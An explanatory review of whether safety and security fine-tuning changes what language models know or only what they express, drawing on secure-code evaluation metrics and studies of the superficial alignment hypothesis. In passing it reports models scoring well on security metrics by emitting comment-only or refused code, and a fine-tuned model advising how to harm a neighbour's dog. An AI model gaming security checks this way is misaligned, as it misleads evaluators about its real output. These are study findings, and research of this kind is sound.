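# Does safety fine-tuning change what a language model knows, or only what it expresses? The evidence from code models

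## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Safety fine-tuning is training that developers give a language model, after it has learned to predict text, to make its outputs less harmful. It can teach a model to decline dangerous requests or, if the model writes code, to avoid security flaws. Researchers disagree about whether this training changes what the model knows or only what it expresses. The answer matters because further training or a clever prompt may bring out knowledge that fine-tuning only suppressed, but neither can bring out knowledge the model never had.

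One example of the difficulty is a request for a Python function that generates an RSA key. RSA is a widely used method of encryption and digital signature, and its strength depends on the length of the key. A code model writes a function that runs but returns a 1024-bit key, which is too short. *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024), a draft guideline from the US standards agency NIST, sets a minimum of 2048 bits for new RSA signatures. The secure function differs from the flawed one only in this number. He, Vero and colleagues (2024) adapted the pair from a real correction on GitHub as training data for their method SafeCoder, described in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*. *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models* (2024) found that ChatGPT made the same mistake in Java, with RSA keys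 of 1024 and even 512 bits in its programs, and traced the mistake to old code still in public repositories.

The short key has several possible causes. The model may never have learned that 2048 bits is the minimum. It may have learned the rule but not applied it, perhaps because the request did not mention security; according to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), generated code defaults to the insecure option unless the developer spells out the security requirement. Or it may have applied the rule incorrectly, for example by defining a constant of 2048 but passing another value to the key generator. In *SoK*, a review of research on secure code generation, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that benchmarks usually record all such cases as the same failure, although each needs a different remedy.

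### How a code model is trained

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each token (a word or a fragment of one) in a huge corpus of text and code from the tokens before it. The probability it gives to a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token, $P(x)=\prod_t P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, and training adjusts the model's weights to raise that probability for the texts in the corpus. This objective doesn't distinguish good code from bad. Public repositories contain plenty of both, and *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) traces insecure patterns such as hard-coded keys and weak cipher modes to those repositories.

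Post-training is all the training that happens after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same kind of prediction as pretraining but far fewer examples. Each example pairs an instruction with a good response, and the model learns to predict the response given the instruction. For ordinary instruction tuning, He and colleagues used 33,000 such examples for code models and 18,000 for general ones.

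Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. A person or another model marks one response in each pair as better, and training raises its probability relative to the other's. In secure coding, a pair can be a vulnerable function and its corrected version.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward function scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward may come from a model of human preferences or, for code, from running tests. Only responses the model produces can earn a reward, so there is little to reinforce when it never produces good ones. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) surveys the full training process for code models, from data curation to reinforcement learning.

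### Refusal training and security fine-tuning

"Safety fine-tuning" covers two kinds of training that have little in common beyond their purpose. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for malware. Security fine-tuning teaches a model to write code without vulnerabilities, mostly in response to harmless requests.

Results on refusal training need not hold for security fine-tuning. A refusal can look much the same whatever the request, so a model only has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and give a stock reply. Secure code has no stock form, because different flaws need different fixes. A longer encryption key, for example, does not make an unsafe database query safe. Refusal training also aims to keep harmful content out of the output, while security fine-tuning aims to get secure code into it. Evidence that a model still holds dangerous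 chemical knowledge after refusal training would therefore not show whether a code model could write a safe database query before it was trained to.

Careless measurement can count refusal as secure coding. A model that refuses to write a program produces no vulnerable code, and Patir and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning for security can conflate the two.

### What counts as knowing a rule

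Researchers have used the word "knowledge" loosely here. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) discusses a common test, under which a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". The trouble is that a model's completions can change when the same fact comes in different words. It is safer to tie the word to particular measurements, and for secure coding there are four:

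- The model answers questions about the rule, such as what the minimum length of an RSA key is.
- It spots the flaw in code that someone gives it, here the 1024 in the call to the key generator.
- It produces the secure version in at least some of many samples.
- Its internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, carry the information. Researchers check this with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the activations.

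A model's answers can disagree with the code it writes. It may answer "2048" to a direct question and still write 1024 into its code. Patir and colleagues put more than 6,000 fixed-answer questions about secure coding to several models. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, scored 95.5% on the questions drawn from a widely used list of secure coding practices, but only 41.2% of its programs on a separate set of 119 coding tasks were both working and secure. Such a difference is called a knowledge-actuation gap. The two percentages are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other doesn't directly measure the gap. Guessing produces some correct answers to fixed-answer questions but almost no correct programs, and 31% of the model's programs did not work at all, which is not a failure of security knowledge.

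A model can also write code that it can recognize as insecure. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that models could identify vulnerabilities in code they had produced. One model commented in its own program, "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!"

A third method is to sample programs from the model. He and colleagues did this for RSA, drawing 100 programs from StarCoder-1B, a small open code model, for each of three tasks, one per programming language. An automatic checker accepted the key length in 85% of the pretrained model's Python programs, 74% of its Go programs and 38% of its Java programs. After ordinary instruction tuning, the figures were 83%, 54% and 0%; when the tuning included SafeCoder, they were 100%, 24% and 0%. Anyone who tested only a tuned version in Java would conclude that the model had never learned the rule, although the pretrained model sometimes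 wrote an acceptable key. Still, a secure sample shows that the model can write the secure version, but not that it used a rule about key lengths. Only a few key lengths are common in real code, so a model can write 2048 just by repeating what it has often seen.

Activations may hold more than any of these tests bring out. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give a definition that makes the comparison exact. For a question $q$, they take every pair of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$, and count how often a scoring method $S$ ranks the correct one higher:

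$$K_q=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs. For the question about the minimum RSA key size, the candidate answers are 512, 1024 and 2048, and 2048 is correct. If the model's output probabilities rank 1024 first, 2048 second and 512 last, the score is 0.5, because the correct answer ranks above only one of the two wrong ones. If a probe on the same model's activations ranks 2048 first, the score is 1. The model then has hidden knowledge in the paper's sense, because more knowledge can be read from its activations than from its output probabilities.

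Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book. The internal score exceeded the best external one by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. A model may therefore know an answer that it never produces. However, the probe is a separate classifier with its own training data, so its success shows that the information is present and readable but doesn't show that the model uses it when it writes.

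### How to tell whether code is secure

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, gives each type of software weakness a number. The short RSA key falls under CWE-326, which MITRE's *Inadequate Encryption Strength* defines as the use of an encryption scheme that is sound in theory but too weak for the protection required. MITRE's *CWE-326* entry classes it as an abstract weakness that typically does not depend on any one language or technology. A CWE number identifies what went wrong, but a programmer needs to know what to do instead. A model could therefore recite the definition of CWE-326 without knowing how long an RSA key should be. Patir and colleagues note that one principle, such as checking all input, applies to many CWEs, and that avoiding one CWE may take several principles.

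Researchers detect weaknesses by analysing the code or attacking it. A static analyser checks source code against expert-written rules without running it. The rule for the RSA case is simple, and CodeQL, the analyser used for the StarCoder figures, applied one of this type. Static analysers can miss subtler errors. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) found that even well-configured general-purpose analysers missed some misuses of encryption that also guards against tampering.

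An exploit test runs the program and attacks it. In SQL injection (CWE-89), for example, an attacker puts database commands into an ordinary input field, so the tester submits such an input and checks whether the database executes the commands. Patir and colleagues argue that a passed exploit test is a property of the code, whereas a static verdict is a property of the checker. This slightly overstates what exploit tests show, since a pass means only that one particular attack failed, but they do catch flaws that static checkers have no rule for.

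RSA keys need a variant of the test, in which the tester runs the function and measures the length of the key it returns. Breaking a 1024-bit key to grade each sample would be impractical. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that breaking an 896-bit RSA challenge in September 2026 took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips.

Generated code needs to be tested for both security and function. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) shows a case where a security-tuned model added only comments to the opening lines it was given. The resulting program had no vulnerability but did nothing. Tests of function alone miss the security flaws that often occur in working programs (*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, 2026).

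The standard measures combine the two checks. They build on pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ programs passes the functional tests, which *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) used for OpenAI's Codex model. (The same paper already counted RSA keys under 2048 bits as clearly insecure.) If $c$ of $n$ samples for a task work, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

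and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. The fraction is the chance that all $k$ programs, drawn at random from the $n$, are failures. Fu and colleagues added secure-pass@k, which puts the number of programs that are both working and secure in place of $c$. They also defined a measure of security conditional on working code, which discards the broken programs first and then asks how likely it is that at least one of $k$ working ones is secure.

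Suppose a model writes 10 programs for one task, 6 of them work, and 2 of those 6 are secure.

| Measure | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| pass@k | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| secure-pass@k | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Security conditional on working code | 0.33 | 0.80 |

If the 4 broken programs contain only comments, a simple "security rate" also counts them as secure and comes to 60%, three times the secure-pass@1. Real evaluations have shown similarly large distortions. Fu and colleagues retested CodeGen, an older code model, after a form of security fine-tuning. Its security rate was 71.9%, but its secure-pass@1 was 29.1%, only about 3 points above the untuned model's. *SEEK* (2026) still treats the newer measures as standard.

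The choice of $k$ matters for the question of knowledge because secure-pass@1 reflects what a model usually does, while secure-pass@k with a large $k$ reflects what it can do at all. In the example, secure-pass@10 is 1.

### Why code is a better test than chat

Graders can reasonably disagree about whether a chat reply is harmful, but not about whether a key has 2048 bits. A computer can also score thousands of programs without human help, and it takes that many samples to support any claim that a model cannot produce something.

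Code also makes it easier to measure knowledge separately from behaviour. A question about the minimum length of an RSA key is harmless, so refusal training should not stop a model from answering it. A model may refuse a question about a nerve agent, and the refusal hides whether it knows the answer. Secure and insecure versions of code can also be compared closely. In the pairs that He and colleagues collected, the changes covered about 9% of the tokens, so researchers can see fairly precisely where training should act. However, the evidence covers a narrow range of cases. Patir and colleagues found that benchmarks concentrate on a few families of weakness and a few languages, especially Python, and mostly test isolated functions.

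### What the evidence has to decide

One view, whose general form is the superficial alignment hypothesis, holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining and that fine-tuning only changes which parts reach the output. The opposing view holds that post-training can also enable a model to produce things that it could not have produced before in any practical number of attempts. Making an output more likely when it was already within reach is elicitation; bringing it within reach is capability creation. The evidence has to decide between them on several points:

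- Does the base model, meaning the model as it stands before the fine-tuning in question, already write the secure version somewhere among many samples? If it does, a higher secure-pass@1 afterwards is elicitation.
- Can the base model state the rule and find the flaw in its own code? If it can, missing knowledge is a poor explanation for the flaw.
- Do its activations distinguish secure from insecure code, and can researchers get secure code by steering, that is, by adding a vector to the activations while the weights stay fixed?
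- Does security fine-tuning raise scores on questions about secure coding, or does it improve only the code?
- Does the improvement extend to weaknesses and languages that were absent from the training examples, and does it survive later training? A gain confined to the trained weaknesses would be hard to square with a single switch from insecure to secure code.
- When a small model keeps writing flawed code after training, does it lack the rule, or does it fail to apply the rule while also getting the rest of the program right?
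- Does refusal training remove harmful knowledge or leave it recoverable? Evidence from secure coding cannot answer this one.

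## The view that fine-tuning changes only what is expressed

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model gains its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, here meaning the post-training that turns a pretrained model into a helpful and harmless assistant, then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A pretrained model can continue a question with an answer, more questions or a forum argument. According to the hypothesis, the good answers are already among these continuations, and post-training makes the model produce them rather than the others.

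### Few examples: the LIMA experiment

If post-training only selects a format, a few examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a pretrained model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts and responses. They took 750 of them from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit and wrote most of the rest themselves, keeping the prompts varied and the style of the answers uniform. They used no preference training or reinforcement learning.

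Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57% of its comparisons. LIMA also did better than a version of LLaMA 65B fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. These ratings measure preference, which depends on style as well as factual accuracy.

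Two smaller experiments in the same paper bear more directly on the hypothesis. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA did not improve with up to 16 times as much training data, although more varied prompts and better answers helped. In the second, adding 30 dialogues to the 1,000 examples raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues are very little to learn conversation from, so the model probably had most of the ability already.

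The evidence on safety was weaker. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples showed the model fully or partly declining a request. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give a celebrity's address, but it recommended a drug to a user who wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's dog.

### Few parameters

Another argument for the hypothesis is that fine-tuning needs to change very little of the model. LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, usually trains less than 1% as many parameters as the model has. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and adjusted only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Their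 method changes a weight matrix $W$ as follows:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from $W$ and describe the few directions in which $W$ acts most strongly. The $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Only the numbers $v_i$ are trained, and many layers share them, so training can do little more than recombine and rescale directions that the model already uses.

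Training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning raised accuracy on word problems from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning of 13 parameters reached 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because a written solution contains many details irrelevant to the answer, all of which the model has to learn, whereas a reward indicates only whether an attempt succeeded. One theory they offer for the overall result is that the model already has the knowledge and only its style has to change, for instance towards longer solutions. This is plausible because the 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, which is too little to hold a method for solving word problems.

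The gain may be smaller than it looks. The paper also lists a score of 88.2% for the same model before this training, taken from other researchers' work, and the improvement over that baseline is under 4 points. The results on a wider set of maths tests are firmer. Training 13 parameters raised the average over six tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, and full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been post-trained, so the result is weak evidence of what pretraining alone provides. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining, and such small updates had less effect on Llama models. The 26 bytes count only the stored change, not the training needed to find it, which used thousands of problems and several attempts at each.

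### A prompt alone

A prompt can sometimes produce assistant-like behaviour without any change to a model's parameters. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, containing general instructions and three sample exchanges. They tested it on 1,000 requests and had OpenAI models grade the responses from 1 to 5. The pretrained Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with the prompt, while its official instruction-tuned version averaged 4.44. The pretrained Llama-2-70B also scored slightly higher than its tuned version, but Llama-2-7B scored slightly lower. On safety, the pretrained Llama-2-7B scored 1.57 with a plain prompt, 4.29 with URIAL and 4.97 with eight examples instead of three, compared with 5.00 for the tuned version.

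Lin and colleagues also compared the models token by token. They had Llama-2-7b-chat write a response and checked, at each position, how highly the pretrained Llama-2-7b ranked the token the tuned model chose. The pretrained model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Most of the remaining tokens related to style, such as "However", or safety, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The two models mostly agreed on tokens that carried facts.

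These percentages overstate the similarity because, at every position, the pretrained model was given what the tuned model had written so far and only had to continue a good answer. They also don't reflect how much each token matters. Two models could write the same RSA function except for the key length, and one function could be secure while the other is not. The comparison does show that the pretrained model could have produced most of the tuned model's tokens, since a token in its top three will often turn up in ordinary sampling.

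An experiment in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) shows how much a few words can steer a response. Whenever a pretrained model with 70 billion parameters had low confidence in the next word, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one. Most of these interventions came early in the response, and a few were enough to make the large model's output as narrow and predictable as a tuned model's, though predictable output can still be wrong.

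Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that one response from Llama 2 Chat often contains useful information that the pretrained model spreads over several samples. When they gave pretrained models sample answers and hints about what to say, the responses were as similar to the tuned model's as the tuned model's responses were to one another. They argue that if a prompt can consistently evoke a capacity, it is reasonable to say that the model has it. However, their hints supplied some of the content, and their questions did not cover coding.

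A prompt can fail even when the model has the ability, so the reverse of their principle does not hold. This makes the results of Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, hard to interpret. They tested URIAL on MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10, and found that it usually trailed official tuned models. The pretrained Llama-3-70B scored 6.40 with the prompt, while its tuned version scored 8.74. Pretrained GPT-4 scored 6.50 with the prompt, and the tuned version scored 8.99.

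Part of the deficit came from the prompt, which had no examples of a second turn. When Zhao and colleagues added some, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned model's 7.73. Sampling settings mattered too. With suitable settings and no examples, a pretrained Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on the first turn, close to the 7.00 it reached with URIAL. In single-turn conversations, a few good examples also worked about as well in the prompt as they did as fine-tuning data. Prompting therefore recovers much of what post-training produces, but it is unclear whether closing the remaining gap requires new abilities or only a better prompt.

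### Task complexity

A common objection to the superficial alignment hypothesis is that it is too vague to be proved false. Suppose fine-tuning improves a model's maths. A supporter can say that the model already had the knowledge and has now learned the format for using it, while a critic can call the same improvement a new capability. Without definitions of "knowledge" and "format", no experiment can settle which of them is right. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, accept this criticism and replace both words with a quantity measured in bits.

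They define a task $T$ by the inputs that can occur, how likely each one is, and a rule for scoring the outputs. In school maths, for example, the inputs are word problems and a correct answer scores 1. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a performance level $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches that level:

$$C(T_\delta)=\min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}$$

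A program that solved 90% of word problems on its own would have to contain everything needed to understand English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. It could be much shorter if it could call on a language model. The conditional complexity gives the program free access to the model's weights $\theta$ and counts only what has to be added:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

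The information that the model holds about the task is the difference between the two:

$$I(T_\delta;\theta)=C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$$

If the shortest program for a task took a billion bits without the model and 10,000 bits with it, the model would hold all but 10,000 of those bits. Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex on their own but need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

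The three older arguments then become three ways to write a short program:

- The program stores a prompt and puts it in front of every input.
- It stores training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before use.
- It stores the trained numbers of an adapter such as LoRA and attaches it to the model.

No general method can compute the true minimum length, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote many programs of each kind and kept the best one at each length. This gives an upper limit on the complexity, since a shorter program may exist. They counted the Python script and 16 bits for each parameter of an ordinary adapter toward the length, but not the standard libraries. They compressed stored text with the model, so text that the model predicts well takes few bits.

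They measured three open pretrained models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, on school maths (GSM8K), translation from English to French, and instructions with checkable rules, such as writing only in lowercase. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems. A program of about 545 bytes raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2%, and one of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. In translation, a 499-byte program raised Olmo3 7B's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 22.63 to 34.43. Following instructions took larger programs, and the best results came at a little over 1.25 megabytes. The shortest good programs mostly used prompts, those of middling length used training examples, and the longest used adapters.

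This is strong evidence for broad skills, because a maths course couldn't fit into 545 bytes. But a narrow rule could, so a short program doesn't show that the model already knew the rule. For example, the sentence "RSA keys must have at least 2048 bits." takes up only 38 bytes uncompressed, and a program containing it might correct a model's key length whether or not the model had known the rule. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also didn't test any safety or secure coding tasks. They mention unsafe tasks only as a future use, to judge how much easier such tasks become when a developer releases a model's weights.

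### What post-training does to task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the maths and instruction measurements on SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B at different points in their training. With randomly initialised weights, no program got Olmo3 7B above 1.1% in maths. After pretraining, the best program reached 67.6%, but it was about 5 million bits long. For SmolLM3, the program with the best maths result was about 50 billion bits long, or 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits, just over a kilobyte, made little further difference to either model.

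This supports the view that pretraining already makes good performance possible and that post-training makes it much easier to elicit. After post-training, a prompt of ordinary length can do what previously took megabytes of added data.

The 6.2-gigabyte figure probably overstates how long the program needs to be, which matters for the hypothesis because an addition of that size is hardly superficial. SmolLM3's 3 billion parameters take up about that much space at 16 bits each, so the program amounts to a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put their largest fine-tuning dataset at about 30 million bits, or under 4 megabytes. A program that stored this dataset and repeated the same training run exactly should produce the same weights, at less than a thousandth of the length.

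The scores are a bigger problem. SmolLM3's best maths result was 58.4% after pretraining and 82.8% after post-training. If post-training only made existing performance easier to reach, some program should have brought the pretrained model close to 82.8%. None of those tried did, though a better one might exist. SmolLM3's post-training was also substantial, at 37.5 billion tokens, and both models' post-training included material for the maths and instruction benchmarks, which could partly explain the higher scores and the shorter programs. If the pretrained checkpoints came from the end of the first training stage, as they did in most of the paper's experiments, the comparison also includes a middle stage, which added 3.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3.

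Task complexity makes the hypothesis much less vague, but it doesn't determine when the hypothesis is false. Critics had pointed out that reasoning scores keep improving with more fine-tuning data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that a task may need little information at one performance level and much more at a higher one, which is why their definition includes $\delta$. However, they don't specify how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for the adaptation to count as superficial. Even if they did, their method could only confirm the hypothesis for a given task, because failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists.

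### Changing only the last layer

The hypothesis can be falsified if it specifies where in the model the changes must be. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, define superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain by restyling its choice of tokens, without changing how it processes the relations between them. They measure it by changing only the model's last step.

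A language model processes text through many layers to produce a list of numbers, $h$, which a final matrix $W$ turns into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze everything in the pretrained model before that final step and added a trainable correction $\Delta W$, so that the scores became $(W+\Delta W)h$. They trained $\Delta W$ to match the tuned model's next-token probabilities on the same text as closely as possible. They wanted to copy whatever part of the tuned model's behaviour the last step can produce, without adding knowledge from anywhere else.

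The main results are for two sizes of Llama 2. AdvBench consists of harmful requests, and TruthfulQA tests whether answers are true and informative.

| Test | Size | Pretrained | With corrected last layer | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, AdvBench | 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| | 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct answers, GSM8K | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
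| True and informative, TruthfulQA | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

The correction also removed all toxic output on a separate test. On average, it recovered 58% of the tuned models' gain in maths and 78% of their gain in truthfulness. The gap on TruthfulQA comes mainly from the larger model; for the smaller one, it is two of 100 test questions. Mistral and Qwen models showed a similar pattern, although 12% of Mistral's responses were still harmful after the correction, compared with 6% for the tuned version.

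The difference between safety and maths is consistent with safety depending more on the opening words of a response. The pretrained and tuned models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens, where the correction removed nearly all of the difference. A response that begins with a refusal tends to continue as one. The correction could produce the right opening only if $h$ already contained enough information about the request, so the pretrained model must have processed that information without using it to refuse.

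In maths, a good opening helps, but the model can still make mistakes in the solution. When asked for the total cost of some pastries, the corrected model laid out the steps like the tuned one and got all three subtotals right, but added them up to $894 instead of $694. On another problem, it multiplied the distance by three only once because it overlooked that a runner did three sprints on each of three days.

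The safety result is less general than it looks. Chen and colleagues trained and tested the correction on separate samples from the same four benchmarks. Every AdvBench request is harmful, so a model that refused everything would also score 0%. Fine-tuning on LIMA's 1,000 examples did much worse, and the 7B model's rate of harmful responses rose from 66% to 84%. A few examples may therefore be enough to teach a helpful style but not reliable refusal, at least in smaller models.

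The safety correction could also be moved between models. Chen and colleagues trained a variant that works from the pretrained model's highest token scores instead of $h$, so that models with the same vocabulary can share it. The variant learned from the 7B model cut the 13B model's harmful responses from 80% to zero. After further fine-tuning had raised a tuned model's rate of harmful responses from 0% to 96%, attaching the correction lowered the rate to 8% and reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only one percentage point.

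By this definition, maths is not wholly superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues disagree with this definition because they see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a change to the last layer can bring out. When they trained only the output layer of Olmo3 7B, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate, and other methods did better with fewer bits. The two papers classify the same skill differently because Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure how much information the adaptation adds, while the other definition depends on whether changing the last layer is enough.

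A study of models' internal activations suggests that the boundary between what a model knows and what it expresses lies before the last layer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six pretrained models with their post-trained versions, asking each to judge whether statements, some of them negated, were true or false. Probes could detect the correct answer almost perfectly from every model's activations, but several of the pretrained models answered badly until post-training corrected them. This fits the hypothesis, since the pretrained models already had the information and post-training taught them to use it.

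However, post-training does not always improve how models use the information. When Laubrock asked the models whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made their answers worse on average, although probes and simple word statistics could distinguish the two kinds of text.

Laubrock joined the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another to find where the changes were. The change in the authorship judgments came from the early layers, and the improvement on negated statements came from the middle ones. The model's representation of the statement itself also contributed to that improvement, strongly in one of the four models examined, so post-training did change the representations to some extent. A change in what a model expresses can therefore begin well before the last layer, and researchers who test only the last layer can mistake such a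 change for new knowledge.

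## The view that post-training can add capabilities, and how to tell

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis mostly accept that a little fine-tuning can fix a model's style, but they argue that post-training also improves abilities that have little to do with style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing sets of examples in maths, coding, instruction following and multi-step question answering. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law, $P\propto D^{1/b}$, where $b$ is a constant for each model and task, so each doubling of the data multiplied accuracy by about the same factor.

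They then used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers of Llama-3 models by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling up to the full training set, which for maths contained 7,500 problems. In another test, Llama-3 8B solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems after fine-tuning on LIMA's 1,000 examples and 46.5% after fine-tuning on 1,000 maths problems. GPT-4o nevertheless preferred the LIMA version's responses 84.4% of the time. The LIMA paper's own preference ratings may therefore be a poor measure of reasoning.

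Post-training can also add facts. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 100 news events from after its training data ended. Its accuracy on questions that combined an event with another fact rose from 12% to 37%, and from 27% to 55% if it had first learned to reason in steps. This is not very surprising, because the fine-tuning text contained the facts. It is harder to tell whether post-training can add an ability that its data does not spell out, and accuracy on a single attempt cannot settle that question.

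### Many attempts by the base model

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as a set of unit tests, gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt at a problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version with 128 attempts.

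The pattern was the same in coding, where a lucky guess almost never passes every unit test. In maths, wrong reasoning can lead to the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base model gave at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

Reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to polarisation, in which training leaves the model solving some problems almost every time and others almost never. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 47.5%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. In one of Yue and colleagues' own training runs,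 pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

They conclude that the base model already contains the reasoning that the trained model uses. As support, they report that the base model assigns the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own most likely ones. They checked this on only two problems, so the pass@k curves are the better evidence.

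Even on this account, some post-training adds capabilities. A model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, beat its base model at every $k$. Yue and colleagues attribute the gain to reasoning patterns from the stronger model. They also leave open whether much longer reinforcement learning would overtake the base model. The sceptical reading is still current. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) cites recent studies as evidence that reinforcement learning mainly amplifies behaviour already in the base model.

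However, the curves do not always cross. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion parameters that writes checkable specifications for programs. With 256 attempts, it solved 85.7% of the test problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed 1 that the starting model solved. The gap narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model was close to the maximum. More attempts might have narrowed it further.

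### From no successes to all of them

The sceptics can point to a reason why reinforcement learning should stop at the base model's limits. In GRPO, the algorithm behind most of these experiments, the model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and each response gets an advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If all 16 responses in a group fail, every reward equals the mean and the group teaches the model nothing. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, the problems that most need new reasoning are then the ones that provide no signal.

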